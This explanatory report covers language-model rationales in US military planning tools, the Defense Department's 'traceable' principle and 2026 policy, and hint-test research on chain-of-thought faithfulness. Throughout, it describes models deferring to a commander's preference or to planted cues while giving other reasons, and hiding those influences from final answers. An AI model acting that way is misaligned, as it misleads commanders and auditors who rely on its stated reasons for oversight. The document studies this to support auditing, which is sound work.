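# Model-written explanations in military decision support and the requirement that AI be traceable

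## What does a commander see when a language model recommends an action?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a human who makes the decision. Armed forces have used computerised decision aids for decades. In the past few years, some of them have begun to include a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so the advice can now arrive as ordinary prose with reasons. A staff officer who asks which of two plans is better gets an answer and a paragraph justifying the choice. The paragraph can read as if a good colleague wrote it, but experimenters have found many cases in which such explanations do not describe what led the program to its choice.

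The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One is that AI be "traceable," which roughly means that personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation. A commander who has read a fluent explanation may feel they already have that understanding.

### Advice and autonomous weapons

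Older decision aids follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone can follow the calculation. Machine-learning systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow.

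*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the wide range of tasks that governments and vendors have proposed into three groups: awareness (such as mapping enemy forces), planning and execution, and prediction. Planning includes drawing up and challenging courses of action, which are candidate plans for a mission. A staff usually prepares several, compares them and recommends one to the commander.

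A decision-support system presents its output on a screen or in a document, and a person has to act on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon, by contrast, as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The directive also requires weapon designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A program that compares two plans doesn't engage targets, so formally a human already exercises that judgement.

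That may be why it has had less attention. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the long international debate over autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that might be more influential. They are also wary of the word "support", because it presumes that the system strengthens a person's judgement when it may weaken it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes one way AI could do this, by filtering the information and shaping the options so that the commander judges only what the software has already selected. The paper is a commentary without data, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, because a commander cannot weigh an option that was never shown.

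### Where the language models are in late 2026

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that the Defense Department opened in December 2025, mainly for back-office work. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, put its users at 1.7 million in September, about half a million of whom used it almost daily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same month. Mazol also said that the models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks. GenAI.mil is not a planning system, but a planner can easily use it to compare two draft plans.

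Palantir's Maven Smart System is closer to operations. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and logistics data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a screen where a yellow box marks a possible target in live video, and the user can select it, view nearby strike assets and compare them by constraints such as time to strike. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). From 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon.

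Much of Maven is computer vision and data fusion. Its language models came through Palantir, which Mathews (2026) called the main channel for the Defense Department's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Georgia Tech's introduction to an article by Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar there, reports that the military combined Claude with Maven for real-time targeting and target prioritisation in Iran and Venezuela. But in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department set a transition of up to six months, so a description of Maven from the spring may be out of date by winter. Models also change quickly. In the Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange for vendors' latest models to enter service within 30 days of public release.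 A staff's familiarity with one model's explanations may therefore soon stop being useful.

The same memorandum named Agent Network, a project to build AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department announced its launch on 25 June 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The system does not itself select or strike targets. The announcement names two suppliers, Palantir and Lumbra, but no language model, and does not describe what reasons, if any, come with the options.

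Two smaller efforts focus on the course of action itself. Thunderforge, reported in March 2025, applies language models, simulations and wargaming to joint planning (DefenseScoop, 2025). Its users are the Indo-Pacific and European commands (Defense One, 2025). The Army Research Laboratory's experimental COA-GPT is meant to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds", according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. These are aims rather than measured results. If they are met, a commander will have an explanation almost at once, but perhaps little time to check what it is based on.

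### Two courses of action and a stray note

In a hypothetical case, a staff asks a language model to compare two courses of action, A and B. The prompt runs to many pages and covers terrain, enemy positions, fuel and ammunition stocks, and estimates of how many civilians live along each route. The pasted material also includes a note that the commander favours B. The model recommends B, and its explanation cites an easier supply line and a lower risk to civilians.

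An officer then deletes the note, changes nothing else and runs the request again. This time the model recommends A. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one reversal could be chance. The officer runs both versions a few dozen times, and the model still recommends B with the note and A without it. The note changed the recommendation, but the model's explanation didn't mention it.

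Everything in the explanation could be true. B's supply line may really be easier, and the model may have given that some weight. But given the same facts without the note, the model recommended A. A commander who read only the explanation would conclude that the model chose B because of logistics and civilian harm, and that an independent analysis happened to agree with what they already thought.

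### Why the reasons are generated text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the prompt into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the arithmetic again on the longer text. This process produces the recommendation "B" and every sentence around it.

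Some of those sentences may form a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model produces before its final answer. The user may see it in full, in summary or not at all. The rationale is the explanation that the model writes for its own recommendation, usually after giving it. Call the prompt *x*, the chain of thought *c*, the recommendation *r* and the rationale *e*. The probability of the whole response is then

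P(*c*, *r*, *e* | *x*) = P(*c* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *c*) × P(*e* | *x*, *c*, *r*)

where the bar means "given". The model writes the three pieces in that order, and each depends on what is already on the page.

The model writes the rationale after the recommendation, so the rationale cannot have influenced it. The model is then continuing a text that contains a long staff prompt and its own answer, and the likely continuation is a good case for that answer, whether it was A or B.

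A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, as it often does on hard problems. A model that writes out a fuel calculation line by line, for example, may need those lines to reach the right total. But the middle term contains *x* as well as *c*, so the note in the prompt can push the model toward B directly, without changing the reasoning text. The note can also work through the reasoning text, by making the model more likely to write down B's advantages than A's. Someone reading that one-sided chain would find that the recommendation followed from it step by step, but would not learn why it was one-sided. Asking the model to give its reasons before its choice does not remove the problem, because the reasons then play the same role as the chain of thought.

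The aircraft-range program can give a readout of its computation by printing the fuel figure and speed it used. A language model produces its "B" through billions of arithmetic operations, and ordinary text generation includes no step for examining them and listing which parts of the prompt mattered. The model produces its rationale through further rounds of prediction. Training shapes that rationale largely by rewarding answers that are right or that people rate highly, and neither reward depends on whether the stated reasons match the arithmetic. The rationale may still match the computation, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

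### Faithful, plausible and correct

A rationale is faithful if it reports the factors that led the model to its answer. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The staff's paragraph on supply and civilian risk is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful rationale would have been less flattering to the software but much more useful as staff work. It would have explained, roughly, that the two courses are close on supply and civilian risk, that A is slightly better, and that the commander's stated preference tipped the answer to B.

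A rationale can be partly faithful, naming some of the real factors and omitting others. Faithfulness is also harder to judge than plausibility. A commander can tell whether a rationale is convincing by reading it, but the officer in the example had to test its faithfulness by changing the prompt and seeing what the model did.

Neither property shows whether the recommendation is correct, meaning the better plan given what the staff could have known. In the table, the recommendation is always B and the rest varies.

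| | Faithful rationale | Unfaithful rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **B is the better plan** | Supply and civilian risk moved the model to B. The rationale cites supply and civilian risk. | The note moved the model to B. The rationale cites supply and civilian risk. |
| **A is the better plan** | An outdated road survey moved the model to B. The rationale cites the survey. | The note moved the model to B. The rationale cites supply and civilian risk. |

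Three of the four cells contain the same rationale, so a commander reading it could be in any of them, and closer reading would not help much in telling which. The exception is the wrong recommendation with a true account of its causes. That account reveals the mistake, and an engineer who knows that a bridge on the route has since collapsed can object. When B is right and the account is false, the operation may go well and everyone may come to trust the model on logistics because of an analysis that did not determine its recommendation. If the commander later leans toward the worse plan, the model may recommend it with an equally fluent rationale.

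Commanders mostly can't check a recommendation directly, as they could a range calculation. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated, and they note that some uncertainty about an enemy's next move is irreducible. A commander who can't verify that the recommended action is better will tend to judge the argument for it instead. The researchers also worry that a natural-language interface encourages operators to think of the system as something like a human companion. People also give incomplete reasons, but a commander generally knows which staff members like to agree with the boss and can discount their advice accordingly.

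### The person who decides

Human oversight means that a person with authority over the outcome can examine a system's output and change or refuse it before it takes effect. The Defense Department's assurances about Agent Network depend on such oversight. In the launch announcement, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

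Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. In the staff's case it would look like an ordinary meeting in which the intelligence officer doubts B, someone points to the paragraph on supply and civilian risk, and the discussion moves on. The commander has read the recommendation, considered the reasons and approved the plan, which meets the formal requirements of oversight. But the commander's own preference tipped the model's answer, and the commander could easily have discounted that influence if the paragraph had mentioned it.

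## What does the "traceable" principle require, and is it still in force?

The traceable principle requires people to understand how an AI system works, how engineers built it and what data they used, but it does not require anyone to explain a particular answer. The staff in the example could therefore comply and still never learn that the note had tipped the recommendation. The principle is probably still in force, at least formally. But the detailed rules that apply it cover only weapon systems, and the orders that President Trump and Secretary Hegseth issued in 2026 stress speed, testing and control instead.

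### The wording of 2019 and 2020

The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, proposed five ethical principles for AI in October 2019. Secretary Mark Esper adopted an edited version on 21 February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the final wording. Under the traceable principle, the department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel" have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

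The Defense Innovation Board had a narrower group in mind. *AI Principles*, the supporting document for its proposal, requires understanding from "technical experts" and places the duty on the department's "AI engineering discipline". Few commanders are technical experts on language models, but a commander who acts on a model's recommendation seems relevant, as do the operator who types the prompt and the lawyer who reviews the plan. The announcement does not explain the change or list who counts as relevant, so an official could still take the phrase to mean mainly engineers and testers.

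"Appropriate" is just as open to interpretation. The board quoted American diplomats who had defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2016. They said they chose "appropriate" because no single standard fits every weapon and situation. The same presumably holds for understanding, since a clerk who uses a model to summarise emails needs less of it than a commander choosing between A and B. But the principle sets no minimum for either.

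These people must understand the technology, how engineers developed it and how the military operates it. For a language model, that includes how it produces a rationale. A commander who had learned this would know not to take the paragraph on supply and civilian risk as a record of the model's computation. So the principle, taken seriously, would give commanders a reason to be careful with rationales, even though it never mentions them.

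The items to audit are methods, data sources, design procedure and documentation. An auditor in the staff's case might ask which model and version the staff used, how the vendor tested it, and where the terrain and population data came from. If the prompt counts as a data source and the software saved it, the auditor would also find the note. But nothing in the files would show that the note had changed the answer.

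Commercial models make even the ordinary audit difficult. Vendors generally do not publish all their training data. They may show the Defense Department more under contract, but an officer who opens Gemini or ChatGPT on GenAI.mil has no obvious way to inspect the model's training data.

### What the board meant by traceability

Nearly all of the board's practical examples are records that people keep about a system. During development, the board wanted the department to receive design documents and details of data sources. It recommended "datasheets", which record how a dataset's creators collected and cleaned it, whom or what it samples, and which uses suit it. It also mentioned "model cards", which give similar information about a trained model.

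For systems already in use, the board suggested logging who had access and for what purpose. One aim was to catch what it called off-label use, meaning use of a system for a task its developers did not intend. An example is a planner asking an office chatbot to compare two courses of action. The board also proposed after-action reviews, but noted that these would require systems to store more data than some small devices in the field can hold.

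The board's most useful suggestion for this problem was to probe systems automatically with hypothetical cases to check for bias, brittleness (failing when an input changes slightly) and a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the conditions it now operates in. The officer who deleted the note and reran the prompt was doing a small version of this. The board proposed this probing as a way to keep a history of a system's performance, particularly for systems that keep learning from new data. It did not discuss comparing the results with the system's own explanations.

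The board discussed explanations elsewhere in the document, under the "reliable" principle. It wrote that the department may need AI that can "explain the logic behind a recommendation or action". It was thinking of decision-support systems, whose recommendations can work well but look unorthodox to people. It argued that understanding the logic was critical to developing trust, at least in the near term. It also thought the level of explanation or assurance should depend on the stakes. A system that puts no life or property at risk might need none, while one used in a mission that puts lives at risk would need more.

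That passage comes closest to what a commander would want, but Esper's adopted text for "reliable" covers only well-defined uses, testing and assurance, so none of the five principles requires an explanation. The board also treated explanation as a way of building trust. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, it could reasonably assume that an explanation of a system's logic would come from a technical method for examining that logic. A language model can produce a plausible rationale without any such method, and that rationale will build trust just as well if it is unfaithful.

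### Does a model-written rationale help to satisfy the principle?

A vendor could make a decent case that a model-written explanation satisfies the "traceable" principle. The principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding, and a commander with an hour to decide will not read datasheets. A short rationale may be the only information about the system's work that reaches the commander. It is also easy to store for an auditor, and it can contain facts that staff can check. For example, if the rationale cites a road survey, an engineer can look up the survey's date.

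Those checks can show that B's supply line really is easier, but they reveal little about how the model arrived at B. The principle concerns understanding of "AI capabilities" and the methods behind them, and a rationale is itself an output of the capability that the auditor is supposed to examine. An auditor can compare an engineer's documentation with code, test results and purchase records. The staff could compare the rationale only with the model's behaviour, and in the example the two did not match.

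An unfaithful rationale can also leave a commander with less understanding than no rationale would, since a commander without one at least knows that they don't know why the model chose B. It would be odd to count a false account as progress toward an "appropriate understanding" of the system's methods.

On balance, a rationale is irrelevant to compliance, and the department should not accept one as a substitute for documentation or testing. Stored rationales can still be useful. A programme office could run a few hundred planning prompts with and without a stated preference from the commander, and record how often the model changed its recommendation and how often its rationale gave that preference as the reason. The principle allows such a test but does not require it. The results would be the kind of auditable documentation the principle describes, and could help a commander decide how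 much weight to give later rationales.

### Directive 3000.09 and the gap for decision support

The principle is only one sentence long, so it needs other documents to put it into practice. One is the 2022 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the department's plan for carrying out the five principles. Another is Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012.

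The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as revised on 25 January 2023, reprints the five principles in full. It requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be consistent with both the principles and the pathway. It also directs the chief digital and AI officer, working with the under secretary for research and engineering, to write "concrete, testable requirements" for them. This is sensible, since nobody can test whether an understanding is "appropriate" until someone has defined the word for a particular system.

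The directive also has its own version of traceability. Designers must choose technology and data that the relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain, to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Because the wording is "explainable *by*" personnel, software that generates fluent explanations of itself would not meet the requirement if the officers responsible could not explain the system themselves. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status, such as which functions are active. Status does not include the reasons for choosing one target over another.

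Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. If a system includes AI, the officials must verify each time that it is consistent with the ethical principles. If engineers later change the algorithms so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval, the process starts again. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of such a waiver within 30 days.

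None of this applies to a program that only compares plans. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" because its purpose is to prevent failures that lead a weapon to attack something its operators did not intend to attack. A language model that recommends B cannot fail in that way, because people still have to adopt the plan and carry it out. Its recommendation can contribute to a bad attack by persuading them, but the directive defines failure in terms of the weapon.

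The boundary is less clear for targeting software. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, cue them to an operator or prioritize them, provided that the operator decides which to engage. If the department treated a tool such as Maven as part of a weapon system, the directive's rules on design and testing would apply to it, but the senior review would not, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes changing the official definition so that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right. Even that change would probably leave out the staff's model, which compares two routes of advance and does not select targets.

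The traceable principle extends to decision-support tools, since Esper's announcement applies all five principles to "both combat and non-combat functions". But the directive's procedures for enforcing the principles don't cover these tools. A major change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms can require new approval from three senior officials, while a vendor can replace the language model in a planning tool without any review under the directive. The new model's rationales may be more or less faithful than the old one's.

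### Section 1533 and the January memorandum

Congress has started to build a separate procedure for assessing AI models in general, in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a team under the chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework for assessing the models that the department uses. The framework has to cover performance, development documentation, testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles", which probably means the five principles of 2020. The team must also vary the depth of assessment according to the risk of the final use, so a model that compares courses of action could face closer study than one that drafts emails.

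This is the best current basis for requiring traceability in decision support because it applies whether or not a system is a weapon. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and left important terms undefined. The team could write a framework that tests rationales thoroughly or one that omits them.

The framework is not due until 1 June 2027, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major systems. A major system is one that has at least 500 users a year in the department and is not used only for research, development or testing. GenAI.mil and Maven have far more users than that. A small planning cell's specialised tool might have fewer, although its advice could matter more than that of a chatbot with a million users. Basumallik and colleagues also object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

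Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 sets a much shorter schedule. It aims to field new models within 30 days of public release, so the department could adopt and retire several generations of models before anyone assesses one under section 1533. Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off in a line quoted by Basumallik and colleagues: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. A model that leans toward the commander's preference and then gives other reasons is a fairly clear case of imperfect alignment.

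Hegseth has a real argument, because if an enemy's staff plans twice as fast, a commander who waits for a perfect audit may lose more lives than one who uses a flawed model. Newer models may also be better at the task. But documentation doesn't always cause much delay. Repeating a prompt with one paragraph removed takes minutes, and a programme office could run an automated set of such tests well within 30 days.

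The memorandum also directed the chief digital and AI officer to bring the department's existing AI policy guidance into line with it. That instruction may affect traceability more than the sentence about speed, because officials could leave Esper's principle unchanged and still cut back the guidance on how programme offices should follow it. Hegseth also required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

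### NSPM-11 and the end of NSM-25

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not use the word "traceable" or refer to the 2020 principles, but its requirements overlap with most of them.

| Principle of 2020 | Nearest requirement in NSPM-11 |
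|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads stay accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy |
| Equitable | Agencies may not develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias" |
| Traceable | None by name; personnel must receive training on AI's capabilities and limitations |
| Reliable | Reliability and robustness, with testing and evaluation |
| Governable | Controllability: people can monitor a system and take corrective action |

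The training requirement in NSPM-11 partly overlaps with the traceable principle. Trump gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to create a curriculum that would keep relevant personnel literate in current AI. If it teaches how language models produce their rationales, it could help a commander more than datasheets would. NSPM-11 also calls for standard methods of testing and evaluation, but it omits the traceable principle's requirement for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design records.

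CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the standard precise and says that, in practice, a system must be secure, tested before use, monitored while it runs, and possible to shut down. A planning model could meet all these conditions and still write unfaithful rationales. It might perform reliably on tests of plan quality, and operators could watch its outputs and shut it down. It might even look steerable if it drifts toward whatever the commander favours, because NSPM-11 defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour toward given objectives.

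NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had signed in October 2024. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, says that NSM-25 stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy. EPIC thinks its replacement offers agencies little help in protecting them. The new text does not mention automation bias. Any safeguard against it in the guidance that accompanied NSM-25 has therefore lost its presidential backing, though an agency may also have put it into its own rules.

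Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", but that phrase probably does not cover the traceable principle. Esper adopted the principle during Trump's first term, more than four years before Biden issued NSM-25, so it can hardly be guidance associated with that memorandum. Directive 3000.09 also predates NSM-25, and Trump ordered it updated rather than removed.

A further clause requires the department to make all its relevant policies consistent with NSPM-11. Traceability seems compatible with NSPM-11, which requires testing, because good records of data and design make testing easier. But NSPM-11 also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wanted to do less documentation could cite those words.

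### What remains unsettled in December 2026

Trump gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the update was due by 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported that it was due in early September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

There seems to have been no reliable public report of a new version of the directive by early December. A 2 December article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), covered the department's plans for a headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems without mentioning a new version, but this is weak evidence because the article is about a different order. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity.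 Congress would probably know of an update, because an earlier defense act requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

The content of an update matters as much as its date. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 with concerns about a rapid revision. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. An update could also improve the directive by extending it to software that recommends military action. NSPM-11 leaves the department free to make either kind of change.

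The standing of the 2020 principles is also uncertain. NSPM-11 does not withdraw them, and no source shows that the department has withdrawn them separately. Esper's announcement is now in a historical collection on the department's website, under a warning that some of the information may be outdated, but an old press release could end up there whether or not the policy had changed. The 2023 directive incorporates the principles, and Congress wrote compliance with ethical principles into section 1533 less than a year ago. Most likely, the 2020 principles remain official policy but senior leaders no longer give them much attention.

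Congress could settle part of this in the defense act for fiscal 2027. In May, a House subcommittee proposed closing almost all of the gap for decision support. Section 1513 of its draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would make the department update its policies on AI that helps with, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. The new policies would have to require testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation. A model that recommends one course of action over another would very likely be covered. Section 1512 would create a framework for deploying new models quickly, so the subcommittee evidently wanted both fast deployment and audits.

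The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also create a repository of data on failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

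Both drafts are committee texts, and it is unclear whether Congress has passed a final act or which parts of the drafts remain in it. The HALO Act is also a bill, so it imposes no duties on the department.

If it became law, the Senate draft would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". For a program with fixed rules, an engineer can write down the logic and an auditor can run it again. For a language model, the easiest record of "logic" to save is the rationale it writes. A department that saved only this would comply by filing a paragraph about supply and civilian risk, without recording the note's effect on the answer. A better record would contain the full prompt, the model's version and its settings, so that someone could later run the model again without the note and see whether the recommendation changed.

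## How often do a model's stated reasons omit what moved it?

Researchers measure faithfulness the same way, by rerunning a saved prompt with one item removed, usually on exam questions. The results vary too much for a single figure. In a test of 12 recent open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), when a cue in the prompt changed a model's answer, the chain of thought failed to acknowledge the cue about one time in ten for the best model and about six times in ten for the worst. The final answers, which ordinary users read, mentioned the cue much less often than the chains of thought.

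### The hint test

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Chen and colleagues built a larger version with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test, now usually called a hint test, runs as follows:

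1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to one particular answer, for example "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the one the cue pointed to.
4. Read the explanations in the cases that remain, and count those that acknowledge the cue.

The result is a simple fraction:

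faithfulness rate = acknowledged switches ÷ all switches to the cued answer

Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions. With the cue, the model switches to the cued answer on 30 of them, switches to some other answer on 5 and keeps its original answer on 65. If 12 of the 30 explanations acknowledge the cue, the acknowledgment rate is 12/30, or 40%. The rate excludes the other 70 questions because nothing suggests that the cue decided those answers. The 18 unacknowledged switches resemble the commander's note.

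Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so 39% of the time. Both are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length was not a sign of candour. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

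### Twelve open-weight models

Two models are too few to show whether low rates are normal. In March 2026, Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. The 498 questions came from two standard exams: 300 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs.

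One cue only reordered the options to put the cued answer first, and it rarely made models switch to that answer. The other five added text to the prompt and produced 10,276 switches. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each explanation treated the cue as a reason for the answer. It classified 69.7% of the explanations as doing so. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

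Model size did not explain the spread in scores. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models did better than older ones in the two families where Young could compare them, DeepSeek and Qwen. That is mildly encouraging, but two families are weak evidence of a trend.

The rates varied greatly with the kind of cue. The table compares the Sonnet judge's rates with those from a more lenient method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

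| Cue | What the prompt adds | Sonnet judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
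| Unethical | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Of the cues tested, the professor's opinion is the closest to a note that the commander favours B. By the stricter measure, the models acknowledged that cue in little more than half of the cases where it changed the answer. They acknowledged a stolen answer key much more often. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations, but that admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently. The experiment did not test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the influences most common in a headquarters, such as rank and earlier decisions, are among those a model is least likely to report.

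The faithfulness rate can mislead a buyer because it ignores how often cues change a model's answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher rate than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%) but also more unacknowledged switches (about 415 against 369), because it switched to the cued answer 1,308 times and Seed only 612 times. On the same 2,490 questions with a text cue, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had about 91 unacknowledged switches. Someone choosing a planning tool should ask for this count as well as the rate.

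### What the user reads

The rates above mostly concern the chain of thought, which many products shorten or hide. Young also searched the chains and the final answers separately for words related to the cue. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they appeared in 93.0% of the chains and 0% of the answers.

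A follow-up, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading cue:

| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought mentions the cue** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Chain of thought omits the cue** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answer did not mention the cue in 67% of these cases, but in most of those the chain of thought did. The answer almost never mentioned a cue that the chain of thought left out. If a staff's software shows a rationale and hides the chain of thought, the staff may therefore be reading the less informative of the two texts.

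The 67% does not apply directly to staff papers, because Young's prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. A brief answer leaves out most things, so some of the gap may come from brevity. Young writes that the models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but a keyword count cannot establish that. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, and the search could miss a paraphrase of the cue. A planner who asks for reasons gets a longer text, which might mention the note more often. But a longer text also gives the model more room to argue for B, and the request does not require that argument to mention the note.

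### Mentioning a cue and depending on it

Suppose the commander's preference for B decided the model's answer, and the model's rationale includes both that preference and an argument that B is also better on supply. A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a reader would probably conclude that the preference was incidental.

This ambiguity accounts for much of the disagreement between measurements. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switches. The rate was 74.4% with keywords alone, 82.6% with keywords plus the panel, and 69.7% with the Sonnet judge. On the professor cue, the panel method accepted 883 explanations that the Sonnet judge rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. Nearly all of those 883 explanations presumably mentioned the professor, but the Sonnet judge did not count the mention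 as a reason.

The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method but seventh under the Sonnet judge. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to accept given this result. No one hand-labeled a sample of the explanations, so there is no independent standard for deciding which classifier was right. A vendor's advertised faithfulness rate of 95% means little unless the vendor also publishes the classifier.

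The problem remains under all three methods, and even the most lenient found no acknowledgement in about one switch in six. The stricter standard seems right for a commander, since the word "commander" appearing in a rationale matters little if the reader can't tell what effect the preference had.

Young also ran each prompt only once, so a model nearly split between two options might have switched by chance, and an explanation that left out the cue would then have been accurate. The cues always pointed to a wrong answer, and models might omit correct inputs from their explanations even more often. In a test by Cornish and Rogers (2025), which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

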